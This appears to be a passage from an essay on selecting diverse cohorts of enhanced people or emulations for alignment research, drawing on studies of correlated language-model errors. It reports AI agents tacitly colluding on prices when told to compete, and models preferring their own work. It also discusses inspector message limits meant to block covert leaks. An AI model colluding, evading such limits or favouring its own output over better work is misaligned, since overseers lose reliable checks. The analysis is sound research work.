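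Hanson is particularly concerned about nepotism among experts, since it can make their professional opinions unreliable. A programme that relied on one lineage would have this problem in an extreme form. If a copy submitted a weak safety proof, its reviewers would also be copies, so they would have the same blind spot and a shared reputation to protect. Hanson expects members of emulated work teams to have varied sources of information and ways of thinking, which is closer to a diverse cohort than to a single lineage.

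In *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, a set of speculative notes, the writer Gwern imagines humans who reproduce by cloning. Like identical twins born at different times, the clones share genes but not memories. Gwern expects clans of clones to specialise in the jobs that suit them and to pass on what they learn about their strengths, illnesses and bad habits. A clan of soldiers could become formidable, and Gwern asks what would stop it from launching a coup. Ruling families might also last much longer, because a talented ruler could have equally talented heirs.

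Knowledge might become private to each clan. Clans could develop their own languages, and their most valuable discoveries might work only for their own members. In Gwern's example, scientists in the clone world "can cure cancer in Mikes", as ours can in mice. A clan would have little reason to test whether its cure worked for others, since the results would mainly help its competitors. The prospect of losing access to the clan's knowledge would also discourage members from leaving.

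An enhancement programme could run into the same difficulty without any wish to keep secrets. It might test a treatment on thousands of copies and find a version that makes them brilliant without harming them, but that version might harm other people. The copies might also explain why an AI was safe in a way that seemed obvious to all of them but that the governments that had to approve it could not understand. Members of a lineage could understand each other so easily that they never learned to explain themselves to outsiders.

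Gwern also expects considerable political disagreement within each clan of clones, because political and religious beliefs are not very heritable. Another failure mode listed in the notes is Doris Finch, a character in the web novel *Worth the Candle* whose copies betray one another. Exact copies of an adult would start with the same politics as well as the same genes, so they would probably disagree less than clones at first. They could still betray each other if the original was selfish.

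### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Nobody has copied a person, but companies run very large numbers of copies of the language models behind chatbots, so the closest measurements come from those models. Many of the studies compare different models rather than copies of one, and different models should be more likely to make independent mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied two collections of language models' answers to multiple-choice questions, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first collection and 60% in the second. If they had picked at random among the wrong answers, they would have matched about 13% and 33% of the time.

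Comparing the models with random choice can overstate how similar their mistakes are, because question writers include plausible wrong answers that people would often choose too. But this doesn't as easily explain the differences between pairs of models. Pairs from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

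Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants its AI model ranked highest. If 20 employers had chosen independently, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% received none, because different models ranked many of the same people low.

Correlations between pairs may understate the problem. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) looked at 67 models and found some open-ended questions in mathematics, coding and science that every model got wrong. No method of voting or choosing among the models' answers can solve those questions. Estimates from pairwise correlations put the share of such questions too low by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. The formula for a group's effective number uses the same kind of correlation, so it could underestimate the risk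 of a failure that affects every member.

### Nine AI judges and about two opinions

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies as judges of how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the most common answer among 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

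Voting barely improved accuracy, with the panel of nine AI judges right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Kohli's model predicted about 94% for independent judges with the same individual accuracy. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies, and choosing the best model from each company made the panel slightly less independent.

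Panels of people did better, with an effective size of 4.0 to 5.8 across three sets of questions. But Kohli estimated this from the overall spread of answers, without tracking individuals, and the correct answer was defined as the one most people gave. The comparison therefore favours people, and the real gap may be smaller.

### Are open-ended answers just as alike?

Research requires new ideas as well as correct judgements. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended questions, such as requests for a slogan or a metaphor. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with identical answers scoring 1. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models to the same question had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1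 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated questions.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that unrelated questions are a poor comparison, since any two slogans for the same product will have a lot in common. When they compared answers that gave different ideas in response to the same question, 20–32% of pairs scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Neither study measured how similar people's answers would be.

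Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the original study's best-known example with 15 newer models. Of 750 metaphors about time, 80.5% compared it to a river. The rest included a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher, so the models could produce less common ideas, and changing the instructions alone made their answers more varied. A programme might similarly get more ideas from its copies by giving them different starting points, but it would be harder to change a belief they all shared, such as that the river was the best metaphor.

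### Teams of identical agents against mixed teams

In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) put up to 30 copies of a small model in a team and let them revise their answers after seeing all the others' answers. On hard multiple-choice questions, 30 copies produced hardly any more variety than one, and most of them had agreed before the discussion began.

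On difficult arithmetic problems, the copies began with more varied answers, but discussion removed most of the variety. Thirty copies that debated had the equivalent of about 1.8 different answers, compared with about six for copies that reconsidered their work alone. The extra answers were less useful because many were just different wrong numbers. Copies that saw irrelevant text in place of their colleagues' answers improved about as much as copies that reconsidered alone, so the improvement seems to have come from trying again rather than from reading one another's answers. Of the changes that Bertalanič and Fortuna tried, only mixing different models raised the limit on what a larger team could add.

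In Yang, Qu and colleagues' *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), two different agents matched or beat 16 identical ones across seven sets of test questions. Giving agents different personas also helped, even without changing the underlying models. They raised accuracy from 75% to 86% when eight agents debated school-level mathematics problems, but lowered it slightly when only two did.

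Mixed teams do not always outperform uniform ones. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) describes one earlier study in which a mixture of models beat any single model, and another in which a team of identical models consistently beat mixed ones. It explains the conflict by arguing that variety helps when the system is good enough at picking the best of the proposed answers, and hurts when it is not. This agrees with the earlier argument that a mixed cohort needs competent judges as well as varied proposals.

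Different models may also coordinate less well than copies of one model. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), six mixed teams scored an average of 3.3 percentage points lower on coordination than the same models did in teams of copies. The mixed teams typically scored higher on the tasks that needed less coordination. A diverse human cohort might face roughly the same trade-off, with better individual contributions but more friction between members.

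### Where copies succeed

Teams of copies can be very productive when something other than a copy checks their work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that its model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Two months later, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) described how a team of 1,000 agents, all running an early version of the same newer model, reproduced the result. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model's version took 30 hours.

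A thousand copies with the same blind spot could not have got a false step past the proof checker, because its result did not depend on their judgment. Their shared weaknesses could only have slowed them down. The agents also had a known route to follow, since Andrew Wiles had proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995. If alignment researchers could reduce their problem to statements that a computer can check, the case for copying one excellent researcher would be much stronger, but the checker still could not show whether a proved statement meant that an AI was safe.

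Copies can also divide up their work. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, in the Chinese outlet Huxiu, 2026) summarises an Anthropic experiment in which 45 agents shared a forum and searched 15 software projects for security flaws. The agents chose where to look and gradually developed tools and specialities. With one Claude model, the coordinated agents found 266 flaws while agents working separately found 21, although the coordinated group used about four times as much computing and searched more of the code. Only 12 flaws were found by both groups. Within the same parts of the code, both groups used about the same amount of computing per flaw.

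The other experiments that 冷眸 describes were less encouraging. Agents from the same model often made the same decision at the same time, which caused congestion. In simulated markets, they could settle on high prices without talking to one another, by reading public signals. When each agent held only part of the information needed for a decision, most groups struggled to combine it. Copies may therefore share information well when their task is to cooperate, but collude when the people in charge want them to compete.

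### Preferring one's own work

An outside reviewer can correct a lineage of copies only if the copies accept the correction. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains how the research group Epoch AI tests models on its own everyday work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and grades them by the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models in the November round met that standard. The models also preferred their own output to better human work.

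If copies of a researcher all favored the same ideas, they might find each other's drafts unusually clear and an outsider's objections confused. An outsider working with ten copies would therefore need the power to block a plan, since one vote in eleven would make almost no difference. People also favor their own ideas, but colleagues who favor different ones can at least argue about them.

### How far this applies to a copied person

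The AI studies probably exaggerate some of the dangers of copying a person. Companies train their models on much of the same text and then tune them to give answers that people like, which may make even unrelated models sound alike. Most of the experiments gave copies the same short task and no time to learn anything. Several used small models far weaker than the best available at the end of 2026. One copy of an emulated researcher could spend ten years studying cryptography while another spent them in government, and the two might come to see the same plan very differently.

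A rough calculation shows how much separate experience could help. Suppose the variance in a copy's errors has an inherited part, a, which all copies share, and a part that grows by e for each year of separate experience. After t years, the correlation between two copies' errors is a/(a + et), so any number of copies is worth at most 1 + et/a independent people. If ten years of separate experience add as much variance as the copies inherited, the limit is two people after ten years and three after twenty. With weekly resets, the limit stays at about one.

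The programme chose copies because they would all keep the character it had tested, but they become useful as independent reviewers only if they start to think differently from one another. Perhaps their professional judgement could change a great deal while their values changed very little, as seems to happen to many people between 40 and 60.

The calculation also assumes that the copies' separate experiences will eventually expose the blind spots they inherited. Some people do overturn their own earlier work. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein published a famous book in 1921 and spent much of his later life explaining what was wrong with it. But in the preface to his second book, he credited Frank Ramsey and Piero Sraffa with helping him see his mistakes. A lineage of Wittgenstein's copies would have had more time to think about the first book, but they would not have had Ramsey's and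 Sraffa's criticism.

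## Choosing a cohort in practice

A programme can choose between a diverse cohort and a monoculture only if it controls who becomes more intelligent. TsviBT doubts that anyone will have much control. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, TsviBT assumes that enhancement will be open to everyone, and does not defend enhancement by arguing that only morally good people would receive it.

### Whether anyone gets to choose

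TsviBT thinks reserving enhancement for good people would be largely infeasible, and ethically fraught even if it were possible. Parents already use embryo screening to lower their children's risk of disease, so once the expensive early development is over, society will have a strong and justified interest in equal access. Other people would also be likely to resist a group that kept an effective method to itself. But TsviBT does not think an inventor must always share a method with everyone immediately.

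That exception might give a programme a few years to choose its own cohort, but it gives the same opportunity to anyone else who develops the technology first. In the discussion under the essay, TsviBT guesses that $200 million to $1 billion might be enough to develop strong germline methods within five or ten years. A reader replied that the money would probably have to go to a country advanced enough for biomedical research but small enough not to interfere with such a large investor, such as Singapore or Costa Rica. The first enhanced people might then be the children of whoever could afford to travel there.

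Early users may also be unusually willing to break norms. A government that allows enhancement in defiance of other countries may also ignore international limits on AI, and one that forces people to accept enhancement may force them to work on AI. Parents who use it early may want to enlist their children in their causes. TsviBT suggests these as possible harms but gives no data. Some early users might be ordinary, such as couples already at a clinic because they carry a genetic disease.

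Even under open access, a programme could choose whom to employ. It could wait until enhanced children had grown up, then hire the ones who had behaved well for twenty years, which would give it the track record that embryos lack. But the people it turned down would still be enhanced, and an AI company could hire them. If one enhanced person is enough to cause a disaster, choosing a team carefully does little to reduce the danger from everyone else.

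### Would open access make people more alike?

Gyngell and Easteal consider what would happen if people could choose freely among many enhancements. They find it plausible that people would come to think in more varied ways, but say the question is open.

An enhancement narrows differences if it helps the people who start lowest the most. Drugs that mimic dopamine, for example, markedly improve poor working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) but improve good working memory much less. If such a drug added 20 points to a score of 90 but only 4 points to a score of 130, the gap would shrink from 40 points to 24. The drug would also be a poor choice for a research cohort, because its members would start near the top and gain little.

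Other enhancements widen differences between people. Caffeine speeds up reactions, but people's genes affect how strongly they respond to it. Some of the fastest people gain a lot and some of the slowest gain little, so the spread in reaction times increases.

People's preferences matter as well. If nearly everyone wanted faster mental processing, the population would cluster at the high end. The trade-off between concentration and creativity would spread people out, because they would differ over whether to take a treatment that improved concentration. People who are bad at blocking out irrelevant information tend to do well on tests of creativity, possibly because their minds wander.

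According to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, the best embryo depends on the parents' values, such as whether they would rather avoid cancer or heart attacks. Parents with different values may therefore choose differently. But the companies Genomic Prediction and Herasight also combine many risks into one overall score, and parents who simply followed the score would all be applying the same values.

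These arguments are about whole populations. A programme that gave all nine of its members the same treatment would have none of the variety that free choice might produce.

### Choosing people before they have values

A programme that enhances embryos can vary only the children's genomes, families and upbringing. It cannot select for different beliefs directly, for example by recruiting a Catholic and a utilitarian, because it has to wait to see what the children come to believe.

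TsviBT expects genetic enhancement to leave most human variation in place. Two people typically differ at about three million places in their DNA, while strong editing would change about 300. Choosing among embryos might change about a thousand, though TsviBT is less sure of that figure. Parents also couldn't steer many mental traits, because nobody can measure them well enough to find the relevant genes.

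This is less reassuring about shared failures than about human variety in general. Engineers would pick those 300 changes for their effects on the brain, and might make many of the same ones in every child. If one of them also weakened empathy, the other three million differences might not help, just as differences in most of their genes did not save the maize hybrids that failed in 1970.

The programme would have more influence over upbringing. Sending all the children to one special school would give them the same teachers, the same heroes and the same idea of a good argument. Leaving them with their families would preserve more variety. Simply choosing families from different countries might not add much variety, because nationality explains little of the variation in people's values.

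Enhanced children might also choose careers other than alignment research. If one in ten became an alignment researcher, a programme would have to enhance about ninety children to get nine researchers. Suppose each child has an independent 0.5% chance of becoming dangerous, and one dangerous person is enough to cause a disaster. The risk of disaster is then 36% with ninety children, compared with 4% with nine. The nine researchers would also have selected themselves, so the programme would have little control over how alike they were.

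### What narrows a cohort by accident

Adult volunteers select themselves too. Organisers of citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen members of the public discuss a policy, have long had this problem. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, note that college graduates are among the groups more likely to accept an invitation, so they are overrepresented among the volunteers.

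An enhancement programme might attract too many reckless people. Suppose one eligible person in ten is reckless, and reckless people are five times as likely as others to volunteer, so that they make up 36% of the volunteers. A group of nine drawn at random from the volunteers would have a reckless majority 18% of the time, compared with 0.09% for a group drawn at random from everyone eligible.

Demanding entrance tests can also make a cohort more uniform, because stricter tests magnify small differences in preparation. Suppose two groups of applicants are the same size and have equally spread-out scores, but one group's average is half a standard deviation higher, perhaps because its members have practised similar puzzles. If the pass mark is one standard deviation above the higher-scoring group's average, that group will supply 70% of the people who pass. If the pass mark is three standard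 deviations above, it will supply 85%.

Cost has a similar effect, particularly with emulation. *Replication Ethics* (2017) points out that scanning one brain and copying the result N times would probably take far fewer resources than scanning N brains. Engineers would also have only one emulation to optimise. If running an emulation for a year costs 1 unit and a scan costs 100, nine copies of one person cost 109 units in the first year, while one emulation each of nine people costs 909. But a programme running a million copies would pay less than 0.1% more in total if it scanned nine people instead of one. Cost is therefore a serious argument for a single lineage only while the programme is small.

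### Genetic predictors that work better for some families

Genetic prediction could make a cohort less diverse without anyone intending it. Researchers have built the predictors mostly from the DNA of people of European descent, and the predictors often work less well for everyone else.

Alemu, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes*, measured how much accuracy genetic predictors built from Europeans' data lose in people of other ancestries. They studied dozens of traits in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, and defined accuracy as the share of the variation between people that a predictor explains. For cognition and education, the predictors kept 43% of their accuracy in people of South Asian ancestry, 15% in people of East Asian ancestry and 12% in people of African ancestry. In all three groups, these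 were the lowest figures for any category of trait.

The effect on embryo selection is large but less than proportional. Let R² be the share of variation that the predictor explains. The expected gain in IQ points from choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos is roughly

15 × 1.54 × √(R²/2).

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and 1.54 is how many standard deviations above average the best of ten typically scores. Halving R² accounts for siblings being more alike genetically than unrelated people. The table assumes an R² of 10% for European families.

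| Family's ancestry | Accuracy kept | Approximate gain from the best of ten embryos |
|---|---|---|
| European | 100% | 5.2 IQ points |
| South Asian | 43% | 3.4 |
| East Asian | 15% | 2.0 |
| African | 12% | 1.8 |

The real gains may well be smaller, because the formula assumes that the predictor works as well among siblings as among strangers. In a UC Davis article, the historian of science Emily Merchant points out that researchers have often studied years of education instead of intelligence because they had too few test results, and that some of the apparent genetic effect comes from the circumstances in which people grew up. That part of the effect would not help parents choose between embryos that would grow up in the same home.

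Predictors lose accuracy across ancestries partly because they mostly use marker variants that people tend to inherit along with the variants that affect the trait. Populations differ in how common these markers are and in how reliably they accompany the variants that affect the trait. Alemu and colleagues found that these differences explained most of the loss in people of African ancestry, but about a third in people of East Asian ancestry and a quarter in those of South Asian ancestry.

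*Evidence standards for multi-ancestry polygenic prediction*, a review, cites two studies in which polygenic scores were about 80% less accurate in African-ancestry groups, across 17 traits in one and 245 in the other. But *Three open questions in polygenic score portability* reports that a person's genetic distance from the people originally studied only weakly predicts how accurate a score is for them. Measures of social and economic position predicted accuracy about as well. Larger studies of other populations should help but may not be enough on their own.

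A programme that wanted the largest possible gains would for now recruit mainly families of European descent. The cohort would not necessarily be a monoculture, because people who share an ancestry can differ in their values and ways of thinking. But it would draw on a narrower range of families and cultures, and people elsewhere would have good reason to resent it.

### Weighing trust against difference

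Even a programme with a free choice might have to give up some trust to get a more diverse cohort. Suppose, using invented percentages, that it is choosing between two cohorts of nine. Members of the similar cohort have known one another for years. Each has a 4% chance of diverging independently, and there is a 3% chance that something they share corrupts all nine. The selectors know the candidates for the mixed cohort less well, so each candidate has a 7% chance of diverging independently. But the members share fewer weaknesses, so the chance of a common cause corrupting all nine is only 0.5%.

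| Diverged members needed to cause a disaster | Risk with the similar cohort | Risk with the mixed cohort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 48% |
| 2 | 7.6% | 13% |
| 3 | 3.4% | 2.6% |
| 5 (a majority) | 3.0% | 0.5% |

The similar cohort is safer if one or two members can cause a disaster, and the mixed cohort is safer if causing one takes three or more. Under majority rule, almost all the risk comes from the common cause, so the mixed cohort is about six times safer. A programme should therefore work out what one member could do alone before deciding how varied the cohort should be.

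Interviewing candidates one at a time would hardly reveal the difference between these cohorts. Counting both sources of risk, a member of the similar cohort has a 6.9% chance of diverging, compared with 7.5% for a member of the mixed cohort. Panels that rank individuals would slightly prefer the members of the similar cohort and miss that they are much more likely to fail together.

Under majority rule, the mixed cohort also remains safer than the similar one until each member's independent risk reaches about 21%, three times the figure in the example. But at that level there would be an 88% chance that at least one member had diverged, so the programme would have to be very sure that no member could do serious harm alone.

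Under majority rule, the common-cause risks of 3% and 0.5% matter most, but no programme could measure them. To be 95% confident that a kind of cohort had a common-cause risk below 3%, a programme would have to observe about a hundred such cohorts without seeing one fail as a whole. The choice of cohort would therefore have to rest on arguments about what its members share.

### Drawing lots within quotas

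Organisers of citizens' assemblies have a well-tested way to get variety. They invite thousands of people at random, and those who accept form a pool. The organisers then set quotas, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40, and draw people from the pool so that the panel meets every quota.

It is difficult to meet the quotas while giving every volunteer a fair chance. An older method filled the panel one person at a time, choosing at random among volunteers who seemed unlikely to make a quota impossible to meet later. In one assembly, 1,727 volunteers competed for 110 places, an average chance of 6.4%, but this method gave some of them a chance of 0.03% or less. An algorithm by Flanigan and colleagues instead constructs a set of complete panels that all meet the quotas. It assigns each panel a probability, making the lowest chance of any volunteer as high as possible, and then draws one panel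 using those probabilities. For the same assembly, this raised the lowest chance to 2.6%.

By June 2021, the Sortition Foundation in Britain had used the method to select more than 40 panels. A later paper, *Fair Sortition Made Transparent* (Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia, 2021), recommends giving every panel on the final list an equal chance of being drawn, which makes the draw easier for the public to follow.

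A lottery would prevent selectors from filling an enhancement programme's cohort with their friends. It would also make the cohort hard to infiltrate. If five conspirators were among 500 qualified candidates for nine places, a simple lottery would admit at least one of them about 9% of the time, and would almost never admit all five. A panel that took the nine highest scorers might admit all five if they had trained for the test. A lottery might also weaken TsviBT's objection to restricted access, since losing a fair draw is easier to accept than being judged not good enough.

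But quotas can correct only for characteristics that organisers know about and can measure. *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021), a commentary on the research, says that quotas "supposedly" compensate for a volunteer pool that is usually very unrepresentative. If the volunteers are unusually reckless, a cohort with the right proportions of women, Buddhists and engineers could still be reckless.

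With nine places, a programme also has room for only a few quotas, and would do better to reserve them for differences that might affect how people diverge, such as their moral outlook, their training or whether they depend on the programme for all their friendships. Flanigan and colleagues' method can also handle other rules, such as never choosing two people from one household. A programme could use similar rules to avoid choosing two people from the same laboratory, or to avoid the faultlines that split teams.

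### Setting a minimum standard before seeking variety

A lottery among everyone willing could select dangerous people, so a programme would want to screen candidates first. In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) propose criteria for choosing the first person to emulate. Candidates should be volunteers aged 21 to 65 who are competent researchers and satisfied with their lives. They should care about the people around them and about humanity, and have little desire for power. A long training period would let the selectors get to know them and give them time to withdraw. Feygin and colleagues would exclude the project's staff and their relatives, because they might feel pressure to volunteer and the team could not judge them objectively.

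Most of these criteria seem sensible for a single person, but applying all of them to nine people could produce a monoculture. Feygin and colleagues also want someone passive who dislikes conflict, and would exclude anyone who deviates significantly from normal behaviour. Nine people who disliked conflict might get along well but fail to tell one another that a plan was dangerous.

A programme could instead set a minimum standard of trustworthiness and choose for variety among everyone who meets it. In the earlier example of a panel scoring 1,000 candidates, the top nine averaged about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 100 would average about 1.8. If the correlation between the scores and real trustworthiness is again 0.5, choosing nine people from the top 100 instead of taking the top nine would lower the cohort's average real trustworthiness by a little under half a standard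 deviation.

In return, the programme can choose among 1.9 trillion possible cohorts of nine instead of only one. This seems worthwhile when the test is crude, because much of the difference between the 9th and the 90th candidate is then noise. It is less worthwhile if the test is accurate, or if a single bad member could cause a disaster.

The programme could reduce the selectors' shared blind spots by having three independent panels choose three members each. An outside group that corrupted one panel would get three of the nine seats, two short of a majority. But the most careless panel would fill as many seats as the others. Giving each panel a veto over the others' choices would fix that but bring back some uniformity, because only candidates acceptable to all three could get in.

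### Using more than one enhancement method

Dividing a cohort among several enhancement methods would limit the damage from a flaw in any one of them, but the methods would differ in strength and timing. Members who had their genes edited as adults might gain much less than members enhanced as embryos, and might be unable to follow or check the others' research.

Someone enhanced as an embryo would start work at least twenty years after an adult treated at the same time. A programme could use such delays by enhancing a few people first and watching them before treating anyone else. If a method has a 3% chance of corrupting everyone who receives it, and any corruption has an 80% chance of showing during the wait, this would cut the risk of unknowingly corrupting the whole cohort from 3% to 0.6%.

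The first group could still do harm despite the wait. If the method corrupted them, the programme would have no other enhanced people to restrain them. Even if it did not, the people waiting might fear that the first group would use its head start to take control. Enhancing everyone at once avoids that fear, but any flaw in the method would then affect them all before anyone noticed it.

An easier precaution is to give some seats to unenhanced people. No treatment could have corrupted them, and they could notice if an old colleague had become cold or grandiose. They would be less useful for spotting an error in a proof that only enhanced people could follow. Gyngell and Easteal expect that some people will always decline enhancement, so a programme should be able to find candidates for these seats.

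### Several lineages instead of one

If brain emulation becomes possible, a programme could copy several people instead of one. Each person's lineage of copies should then have one vote, whatever its size, since otherwise the largest lineage could outvote the rest. Suppose each lineage has an independent 5% chance of diverging as a whole, and there is a 1% chance that a flaw in the emulation software corrupts all of them.

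| Number of lineages | Risk if a majority of lineages must diverge | Risk if one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 1.7% | 15% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 23% |
| 9 | 1.0% | 38% |

Under majority rule, most of the benefit comes from going from one lineage to three. Beyond five, the shared software accounts for nearly all the remaining risk, so a second version of the software would help more than a sixth lineage. If a single lineage can cause a disaster on its own, each added lineage increases the risk.

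Several lineages could limit that danger by watching one another. Shulman proposes joint teams of inspectors to enforce treaties. The inspectors would work inside a program that protects them from tampering, and anyone could read its code. They would all see the same evidence, and any one of them could raise the alarm.

The inspectors may send only short, public messages, so that they cannot smuggle out secrets in code. If an inspector could send one of 16 standard messages a day, each would carry four bits of information, and leaking a one-megabyte file would take more than 5,000 years. If the inspectors were also reset regularly, a country could let them look almost anywhere without fearing that its rival would use what they learned in an attack.

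A research programme could adopt the same arrangement, with one copy from each of three lineages reviewing every experiment. If each had an independent 10% chance of helping to hide a violation, all three would do so only 0.1% of the time. Three reviewers would also raise more false alarms than one. If each raised a false alarm in 2% of harmless cases, the team would raise at least one in about 6%. That rate is tolerable if an alarm only pauses the work and a majority then decides what to do.

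Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, give another reason to begin with more than one person. They suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because the first generation of emulations would then be larger. Presumably many scans would already exist when someone got the software to work, so several people could be emulated from the start. They call this prediction weaker than their others and more dependent on the scenario. A larger first generation could also include more unvetted people, so a programme would benefit most if it had chosen carefully whom to scan.

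They also conclude that emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing time, but is more likely to destabilise international politics if that time is easy to steal. If three lineages ran on the same insecure computers, one thief could delete two of them and fill the machines with copies of the third.
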